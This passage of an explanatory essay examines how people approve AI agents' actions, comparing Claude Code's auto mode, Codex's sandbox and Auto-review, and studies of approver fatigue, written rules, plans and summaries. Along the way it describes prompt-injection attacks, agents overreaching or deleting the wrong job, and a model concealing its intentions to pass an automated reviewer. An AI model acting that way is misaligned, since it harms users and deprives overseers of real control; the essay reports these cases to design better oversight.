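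These choices are not always careless. Someone who lets her agent run a harmless command without asking saves her attention for other requests. But according to Anthropic, many of the rules allowed agents to run any code in a programming language without asking, which in practice allows almost anything.

A visible failure can restore a person's attention, although perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success restores complacency.

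Participants also did better after seeing their results halfway through the study, fixing 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognising what was wrong. So approvers can miss mistakes for reasons other than inattention, and some may improve once they learn what they have been missing.

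Loss of skill would be harder to reverse than fatigue, because rest would not restore it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, argues that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, including critical thinking and knowledge of the task. For example, a clinic manager who no longer prepares files herself may forget which records tend to end up in the wrong place.

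There is still little evidence that relying on AI agents makes approvers worse at spotting bad requests. The paper cites people's own reports, research on earlier kinds of automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone can spot a bad request. To find out, someone would have to test the same approvers without the agent's help, before and after months of relying on it.

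There is better evidence that skill matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If relying on agents does wear down people's knowledge of the work, practice in supervising agents may not make up for it.

The same position paper describes how training could reinforce the problem. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, agents will learn to write confident requests. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

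### Not seeing the reason, or seeing it and not acting

An approver who lets a bad action through may have missed the reason against it, or recognised the reason and approved anyway. Anthropic's experiment does not distinguish between the two. Some of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command may have understood the danger and decided it didn't matter in a test environment.

*Looks Fine to Me* separates the two much better, because the researchers recorded what each participant checked. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed the checks that came with the task but broke a less obvious requirement. One program, for example, ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of these tasks but fixed the mistake in only 28. The 43 failures divide as follows.

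| What went wrong | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 34 |
| The participant produced such evidence but did not realise what it meant | 5 |
| The participant recognised the mistake but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant did not recognise the mistake. In the other four, the participant may have been unable rather than unwilling to correct the code. Many participants did check, but they checked the wrong thing, for instance by rerunning an example that contained no refund. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

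In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated completely in only 12.2%. They mostly kept control even when they trusted the system. But any optimism about people's willingness to check should be tempered, because a check can be inadequate, as the participants who reran an example without a refund found.

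Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had no reason to hand in code they knew was wrong, so the study was not designed to find people who see a problem and ignore it. An approver with a deadline does have a reason to ignore one. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Some may have noticed the error and left it, like the clerk who knew a file was too long but did not want to spend twenty minutes trimming it. Others may have looked less hard because they didn't want to find anything.

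A person can have a reason to examine a request as well as a reason to refuse it. Users who switch off permission prompts usually know that an agent can do damage. In the interviews that preceded the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant admitted to accepting AI output without evaluating it and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about such incidents evidently doesn't ensure careful review, although developers who approve freely may also run into more incidents.

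The evidence mostly suggests that approvers don't see the reason against the particular action they are approving. Many do see the general reason to look more closely but don't act on it, sometimes sensibly, because they have hundreds of requests and other work to do. The clinic's manager would very likely refuse to send a stranger's test results if the first line of the request mentioned them. But if they are on page 40 of a file that she has nine seconds to approve, she will probably send them without noticing.

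## How do existing approval schemes decide when to ask?

A manager checking a forty-page file for one misfiled page can't also examine a hundred glove orders, so it matters a great deal what triggers a request for her approval. Products use half a dozen triggers and usually combine several. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that, as of April 2026, 16 of 21 agent systems in production limited where the agent could act, 15 asked people to approve actions as they came up, and 14 followed written policies.

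### Asking about everything, or following a list

The strictest schemes ask about every action, usually with an exception for reading, so that nobody has to predict which actions will go wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual used to be the default, but most new sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual, so an American clinic may well do so too.

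Lists of allowed and denied actions save the user from answering the same question twice. Claude Code checks its allow, ask and deny rules before anything else, and a deny rule still applies in the mode that skips permission prompts. Another mode, for unattended jobs, refuses any action that would otherwise require asking the user.

A list of actions that need approval can only match what an action looks like. Anthropic warns that a rule to ask before commands beginning "git push", which publish code, misses the command if an option comes between "git" and "push". Similarly, if a clinic made its agent ask before emailing an insurer, the agent could still share a file through a web link without asking.

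### Reversibility, cost and confidence

Other schemes sort actions by how bad a mistake would be. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends any remaining actions to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Huang and Zhou set no thresholds, but warn that a classification that is too coarse blocks safe actions, while one that is too fine becomes a burden to maintain.

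Someone also has to specify which actions the gate should treat as irreversible. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies partly on labels that come with each tool. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool is labelled destructive. If the maker of the clinic's records software forgot to label its delete function, calling that function would not trigger this rule.

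Cost is easier to check. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits on the damage an agent can do, including budget caps. The clinic could let its agent spend up to $100 on an order without asking. Ten orders of $90 would all pass, so the clinic would need a daily cap as well.

A confidence trigger makes the agent ask when its confidence is low, as in the combined rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. It has the advantage of using the agent's information about the particular case, but it doesn't help when the agent is confident and wrong. Products can also discourage such questions. For example, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for it.

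Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a failure in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had doubted its guess, it could have asked. Auto mode relies on a second model to detect that the user never named that job.

### Leaving the sandbox

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, around the files an agent can change and the network connections it can make. As OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, the agent works without interruption inside this boundary, and the software prompts the user for approval only when the agent needs to cross it. The user then relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

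OpenAI's Codex has two main settings, the sandbox and the approval policy. The sandbox can be read-only, allow edits within the project folder, or be off. The approval policy can require Codex to ask when it needs to leave the sandbox, or let it run without ever asking. OpenAI recommends starting with the "Ask for approval" mode, which allows edits in the project folder, keeps network access off and sends approval requests to the user. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

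This works well for programming because most of the work happens in one folder and programmers keep earlier versions of their files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Most of the clinic agent's useful work, however, is sending things to suppliers, patients and insurers, so nearly every action that mattered would cross the boundary.

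### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines several of these triggers. For each action the agent proposes, Claude Code goes through the following steps:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, but sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit the project, except for protected files such as Claude's own settings.
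3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, the second model that reviews actions.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. When Claude Code sends it a request directly, the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because they might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. A separate check scans the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

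The default rules block many actions, including downloading and running unknown code, changing live systems, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive details to people the user hasn't authorised to receive them. A user can lift many of these blocks by describing the exact action, and each permission normally covers one action. Asking Claude to clean up a project doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's published history, so the user has to request that step specifically.

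The classifier cannot approve some actions. The built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders is a "hard deny", which even an explicit request does not override. To send the data anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. When the agent tries to delete something like the user's whole home folder, Claude Code normally shows a terminal prompt and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

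Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for a review before changing a live system. The classifier then blocks that action until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the review is done. But the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation and removes the message that set it. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

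After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. In a run with no user to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task.

Three blocks in a row are a more useful signal than twenty in total. In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so they suggest that the agent keeps trying to get the same result or that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems.

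### Reasons that never reach the classifier

The original classifier made a quick first pass that erred towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second pass could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

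In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Similarly, a clerk might know that a file is sensitive but take "please deal with the insurer" as permission to send all of it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, but it did worse on these cases. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. These results support the chosen design, at least for programming.

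Withholding tool results from the classifier would be a serious drawback at the clinic, because the nurse's email about latex, the scanned letter from the lawyer and the insurer's request for a single visit all reach the agent as tool results. The classifier could not respond to them, however well it reasoned. It could still stop the agent from sending a file without permission, but it couldn't tell that the permission was for March only unless the manager had said so. Auto mode lets an organisation's own software attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read, so the clinic could partly fix this with a note stating which visit the insurer had asked about.

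### Does auto mode prevent more harm than manual approval?

In sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least level 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. The data included only sessions from accounts whose owners had agreed to share it.

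These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. For example, each mode could have 20,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the systems flagged all 63 in both modes, along with 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm. This could happen if blocked attempts look alarming in the logs. A session in which the classifier stopped a mass deletion might get flagged even though nobody lost any data.

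Users' choice of mode matters too, because Anthropic had told people not to use auto mode in place of careful review of high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have kept the most dangerous work in manual mode, so a mistake there was more likely to reach level 7.

Even in manual mode, users' own allow rules let some commands run without a prompt, and these commands may have caused some of the harm in manual sessions. If so, checking them would be an advantage of auto mode, but the difference in harm between the two modes would be weaker evidence of how well people review what they are shown.

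Selection could also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, and more can go wrong in a longer session, so the difference per action might be larger than the difference per session.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, which allows a better comparison. Among users who had never chosen a mode, a study could compare the number of serious harms per thousand sessions, flagged or not, before and after the change. It would still have to account for any change of model in the same weeks, but users would no longer be choosing their own group.

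### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, which decides in the user's place whether the agent may act outside the sandbox. It allows low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them, and refuses critical-risk ones. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no deny rule matches.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
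|---|---|---|
| Is it the default? | Yes, in most sessions | No, the user turns it on |
| What does it review? | Most actions that the rules don't settle, apart from reading and project edits | Requests that would otherwise wait for the user, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| Does the reviewer receive tool results? | Not in requests Claude Code sends directly | Yes, relevant ones |
| When does it give up? | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
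| What happens then? | The user gets permission prompts again | The agent's current turn ends |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the reviewer can look things up, though it rarely does, and that it never receives the agent's hidden reasoning. It does receive tool results, so it could in principle notice that an insurer asked about one visit. Reading those results also exposes it to any misleading text the agent has read.

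In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 actions left the sandbox, and manual approval would have interrupted people for each one. Auto-review examined all 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

Those numbers measure how little the reviewer interrupts people, not how much it misses. Separately, it accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which is reassuring only if the users had read them. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety mostly on artificial cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases where an agent went too far on its own initiative, and 99.3% of the main kinds of hidden-instruction attack.

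Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by trying 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is limited evidence about the reviewers, because even with no reviewer the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, whereas the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about 70% lower with Auto-review than without it.

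### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An organisation can relax approval as the agent shows that it is reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The report advises developers to base an agent's autonomy on its performance record instead of fixing it in advance. It also recommends continuous independent monitoring, because an agent that accumulates memories may stop behaving as it did when the organisation approved it.

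The length of the record an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the clinic can tolerate one bad glove order in a hundred, about 300 orders without a mistake would be good evidence that the agent meets that standard. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one file release in 10,000 goes wrong, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean releases. At 1,000 a year that would take thirty years, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then. Agents can earn autonomy through ordinary work when the work is frequent and mistakes do little harm, but for rare and serious mistakes the clinic would have to plant test cases.

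The Consensus would drop an approval request because *a*, the agent's chance of holding back, had risen, whereas Anthropic dropped requests largely because its experiment had found that *h*, the approver's chance of refusing, was low.

### The four clinic actions under each scheme

Suppose the manager has told the agent, without giving details, to keep the cupboards stocked, answer the mail, clear out old records and handle insurers' requests. The table applies the published rules of three schemes to her agent, though the schemes were not designed with clinics in mind. The last column repeats the decision rule's results for the invented numbers used earlier.

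| Action | Reversibility and impact | Codex's sandbox, user approves | Claude Code's auto mode | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves | Goes ahead | Asks | Probably goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Reply to complaint | Asks | Asks | Probably goes ahead, unless it includes sensitive details | Asks |
| Delete old records | Asks | Asks, if the tool's label says destructive | Blocks, unless she named the records | Asks |
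| Send file to insurer | Asks | Asks | Probably blocks, unless she named the contents and the insurer | Asks only if she has time for a careful review |

Every scheme can stop the deletion. The sandbox also blocks the glove order, which has to leave the clinic's computer, unless the clinic has listed the supplier as a permitted destination. Auto mode would probably allow the reply to the complaint, because the agent was told to answer mail and a polite but unfair letter breaks none of auto mode's rules. The patient may still be owed a person's consideration, but auto mode doesn't check for that.

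The reversibility scheme and the decision rule agree about the gloves for different reasons. If the clinic removed the agent's access to the mailbox, the agent could no longer learn of the nurse's allergy, and *a* would fall from 90% to zero. A glance at each order would then be worth $0.90 and cost $0.50, so the decision rule would require approval. The reversibility scheme would still allow the order without approval, because the price and the returns policy would be the same.

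The file shows the opposite problem, a serious action that has become routine. Suppose the agent improves until it stops 99% of bad releases. A careful review would then prevent an expected loss of only $0.40 and still cost $2.50. A scheme based on reversibility and impact would still hold every file for review, because a release would be as sensitive and as hard to undo as before. Reviewing those files would take time the manager could have spent on the complaint.

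Risk rules also miss harmless acts that nobody authorised. While ordering gloves, the agent might enrol the clinic in the supplier's loyalty scheme. A risk rule would not flag this, because membership is free and the clinic can cancel it. AuthorizationBench suggests that harmless overreach is about as common as harmful overreach.

The decision rule does no better here. Even if there were a 90% chance that the manager would object and she caught half of such cases, each request would be worth only $0.45 when the potential loss is $1. Auto mode is meant to block actions that go beyond the user's request, but most of its published rules concern dangerous actions, so it might allow the enrolment too. A simple rule against the agent opening accounts would block the enrolment without asking anyone.

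### The case for simple triggers

Despite these failures, a trigger based on risk has a great advantage over one based on responsiveness because ordinary code can check it. A program can compare an order with a $100 limit, or a recipient with a list, and get the same answer every time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* contrasts this with asking a model whether opening a particular file is relevant to a task. The model's answer depends on unstated assumptions, and an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that judges it.

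A spending limit also requires no theory of the agent's mind, because it works whether the agent understands its instructions, imitates someone who does, or is hiding what it wants. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that conceals its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless. The limit stays valid when the supplier changes the model, whereas the clinic would have to measure *a* again.

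People can find the flaws in a simple trigger beforehand by reading it. A close reading of the rule about "git push" shows which commands it will miss, and the rule can then be rewritten. Developers can't inspect a classifier this way, so they have to find its mistakes by testing, and fixing one may introduce another. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode after attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed but began to miss about 2% of those it had caught.

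Code can check only some things, though. It can detect that a letter is going to a patient but not that the letter is unfair to the receptionist, and it can count the pages in a file but not identify whose test results are on page 40. The predictability of its failures also helps only if someone looks for them before the agent encounters them.

A clinic that has tested neither its agent nor its manager has no good estimates of *a* or *h*, so it should start with limits on cost, recipients and deletion. It can add an approval request whenever it learns of a reason the agent could not have known, such as one given in a letter that came by post. Before it removes a request from a serious action, it should have evidence from planted cases that the agent or another check stops the mistakes the request was meant to catch.

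## What works better than approving actions one at a time?

Principals can set a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients in advance, so nobody has to be watching when the agent acts. But such limits can't cover whether the clinic's agent is fair to the receptionist when it answers a complaint. Baum and colleagues propose that principals also write down reasons such as fairness in advance, in what they call a normative agenda.

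### Putting reasons in writing

Their main example is the agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each of its refusals is sensible, but over a week they leave her students neglected. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so having it would help her little if she had to approve each one. It also forwards her unpublished manuscript about six times, always to someone who asked for it and could use it. Together, these emails spread confidential work much further than she would accept, but she might well have approved any one of them if the agent had asked.

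A human secretary would learn from working in the department, or from talking with her, that students come first. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no such background and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. She therefore has to spell out her distal reasons, which are the plans, roles and values behind her everyday choices. An agenda has four parts, illustrated here with invented entries.

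| Part of the agenda | Research group | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep up with correspondence, and protect time for students | Answer insurers promptly without releasing more than they need |
| Limits of authority | Never send unpublished work outside the group | Never delete a record |
| Considerations | Students ask late because their problems come up late | Patients expect psychiatrists' letters to stay private |
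| Conditions for returning to a person | A second refusal to the same student | A request covering more than one visit |

Standing rules could express the limits and the conditions for returning to a person. Considerations are harder to write as rules because one can outweigh another. For example, the head of the group might let the agent turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. She can't list every such exception, so the agent has to understand why she usually says no.

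This part of the agenda therefore works only as well as the agent responds to reasons, which agents currently do unevenly. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is just a statement of intent if nothing makes the agent follow it. They would back it with software restrictions that hold whatever the agent is inclined to do, and would postpone a high-risk deployment that nobody could oversee in this way.

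### Revising the agenda

Nobody can write a complete agenda on the first try, so Baum and colleagues want the principal to revise it after inspecting what the agent did. After reading a week's refusals, the head of the group might realize that she cares more about supervision than she had written down. She might also find cases where two of her considerations conflicted and the agent had to guess which mattered more. Students who lost out should also be able to object.

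She will notice the pattern only if she sees the refusals together. A summary showing that 22 of 30 refusals went to students takes a few seconds to read, but the pattern is much harder to find in raw logs. Inspections can also become a formality, just as approvals can. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing their agents' logs and reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of information.

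Inspection also comes too late to fix some mistakes. The head of the group can still meet a neglected student next week, but the clinic can't take back a file that a stranger has read. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. The clinic therefore still needs a limit or an approval gate for actions that cause immediate damage.

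### Could the agenda be an illusion of control?

A principal with a written agenda and inspection records will seem to be in control, whether or not she is. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing research by Faas and colleagues on how a human's presence can make decisions seem legitimate when that person had no real control over them.

They reply that their account can't prevent the illusion but makes it easier to detect. A genuine agenda gives reasons, whereas a document written to satisfy a regulator may contain only a checklist. A genuine inspection compares the agent's conduct over time with those reasons. The principal must answer for any harm even if she completed all the paperwork.

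The duty to answer may encourage her to take the work seriously, but it doesn't help anyone tell beforehand whether she has control. A more direct test is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does, which is another of their requirements. If the head of the group adds to the agenda that students come first, and the next week's refusals look the same as before, the agenda isn't controlling the agent's behaviour.

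### When people wrote their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven were overreach. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

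| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The comparison with automated review is also weak evidence of how well a model can block actions, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who made the final decisions.

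The rules themselves allowed few overreach actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules prompted participants about the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those, so 148 ran in total. If they had approved prompts at the same 40% rate as the people who were asked about every action, about 95 overreach actions would have run, or 39% of the total, almost the same as in the other group.

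It is unclear why they approved so many more. Someone who has just written her own rules may assume that whatever reaches her is roughly what she wanted. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. But the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among the people originally assigned at random.

Some participants also approved actions that they had ruled out before the simulated day, when they answered questions about what an agent should be allowed to do. Under "ask" rules, participants were asked 56 times to approve an overreach action that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions, although "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

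Yan's experiment didn't test a normative agenda. Participants gave one answer for each broad category and couldn't explain their purposes, add considerations, or revise a rule after seeing its effects. An agenda could have distinguished the airport ride the user had requested from the $12 of unrequested travel insurance. The experiment also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

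The experiment is still a reason for caution about the conditions under which an agent returns a decision to a person. Each condition brings back ordinary approval with all its weaknesses, so an agenda that returns most decisions to the principal settles very little in advance. Participants in all three groups also reported high control, which supports the worry about an illusion of control. The clinic's manager should use "ask" only when she expects to know something the agent doesn't, such as what came in the post.

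Yan suggests showing people how many prompts "ask" is likely to produce before they choose it. Another suggestion is for the system to learn from repeated approvals, so that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, it offers a rule allowing them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, in which case the new rule would make a careless decision permanent. The clinic would do better to base new rules on cases that someone has reviewed properly.

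### Approving a plan

A plan combines many steps into one request, so the manager could give it more attention than she could give each step. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, but that rate doesn't show whether they catch the flaws that matter. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners and found that people skim plans too. Six read them only briefly or let them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

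That can be reasonable in programming. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the resulting code line by line. Once a patient has read a letter, though, it is too late for the clinic's manager to check it.

Sometimes even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed the problem. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. Felder and colleagues therefore built Waypoint, which requires the agent to state the assumptions behind its plan, the evidence for each, and the sources it could not check. The reader can reject an assumption, comment on a passage, or add a test that the finished work must pass.

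A plan in this form could help the clinic with its old records. If it included the lines "Assumes no former patient is in a legal dispute. Not checked: paper post," a manager who had opened the lawyer's letter would see at once that the assumption was wrong. The request "Delete 212 inactive records" would give her no reason to think of the letter.

In a trial, 16 developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the normal planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and spent longer reviewing.

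This study compared two ways to review plans, so it doesn't show whether approving plans is better than approving single actions. Given Yan's results, feeling in control is also weak evidence. A more informative test would be to plant the same false assumption in both kinds of plan and count how many people found it.

Approving a good plan also achieves little if the agent then does something else. Felder and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied 16,991 runs by programming agents and found that the agents frequently departed from their plans and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. An approval gate could enforce part of a plan. For example, if the manager approves sending the March records, the export function could block all other pages until she approves a new plan.

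### Showing what an action would do

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives better evidence that changing a request can change the decision. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and someone can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step and the user's original instruction.

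The researchers tested four kinds of request, each on 20 people. Every participant decided on six unsafe actions and six sound ones.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions refused | Sound actions refused | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 57% | 10% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
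| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 68% | 13% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 76% | 14% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

The difference column is a simple measure of responsiveness to reasons, because someone who refused requests at random would score about zero. The difference rose from 37 to 62 points, so the better requests did more than make people suspicious of every request.

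Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around their effect reduced unsafe approvals by about another 8 points, but with so few participants, the true change could be anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Reorganising the facts made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants wrongly approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

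The request with the best results described the effect but left the participant to judge whether it broke the user's instructions. The description came from the software's record of events, so it did not depend on the agent's account. Attackers may also try to influence what reviewers read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that Google DeepMind's work anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias.

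An incorrect summary from trusted software could mislead people just as badly. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement in a summary to the events behind it, and want further research on whether reviewers notice errors.

Software can use the same record to block some actions without involving anyone. In 240 simulated runs containing malicious instructions, agents carried out unauthorised actions in 110 when nothing blocked them, and in 13 when software blocked every action it judged to be a violation or could not assess. Blocking only slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks agents completed, from 214 to 206 of 240. The reduction was larger when part of the record was missing, because the software then blocked many more actions it could not assess.

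Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people these uncertain cases with a statement of what evidence is missing. At the clinic, software could block any page that isn't from the visit an insurer named, and the manager would see only requests that don't clearly identify a visit.

The manager should also be able to change an action, not just accept or refuse it. The Singapore Consensus describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add information before it runs. With that option, she could cut a fifteen-year file down to March instead of refusing it and starting again.

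### Who approves, and for what reason

The manager may want to clear the insurers' requests by five o'clock, which gives her a motive to review them less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it going ahead. The paper does not report a trial of this with AI agents.

Separating the roles would help most with approvers who see a problem and let it pass, because a colleague with no deadline would find it easier to refuse. But the evidence suggests that approvers usually miss the problem. A colleague from another department would also know less about the clinic's patients and would not have read the lawyer's letter, so the change could improve reactivity but reduce receptivity.

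It probably suits a company deciding whether to release a product, where the team that built it is impatient and a separate group can take days to study the evidence. The paper also suggests removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. That looks better for the clinic, because the person who knows the files could keep the job without being penalised for slowness.

The paper also suggests asking approvers to explain their decisions, for instance by naming the assumption their approval rests on. But explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

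The evidence is more encouraging for a related idea, having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that interventions like this, which make people stop and think, can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. However, choosing an answer with an AI's help differs from approving an agent's action, and the finding doesn't show that writing a justification would help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance.

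The manager could apply the idea by reading the insurer's request and noting "March visit only" before she sees the agent's selection. If the selection then ran to forty pages, the mismatch would be obvious. A reason written afterwards is easier to fake, since she could type "checked, fine" a hundred times a day. Such a reason would still give a patient something to dispute, so the clinic might require one for a few serious decisions.

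### Planting errors to measure the approver

These changes don't measure how often the clinic's own manager would refuse a bad request, which is the quantity *h* in the decision rule. The clinic can find out by planting bad requests. Pistillo and colleagues point to precedents in American regulation. Airport security officers see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed similar exercises to test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice.

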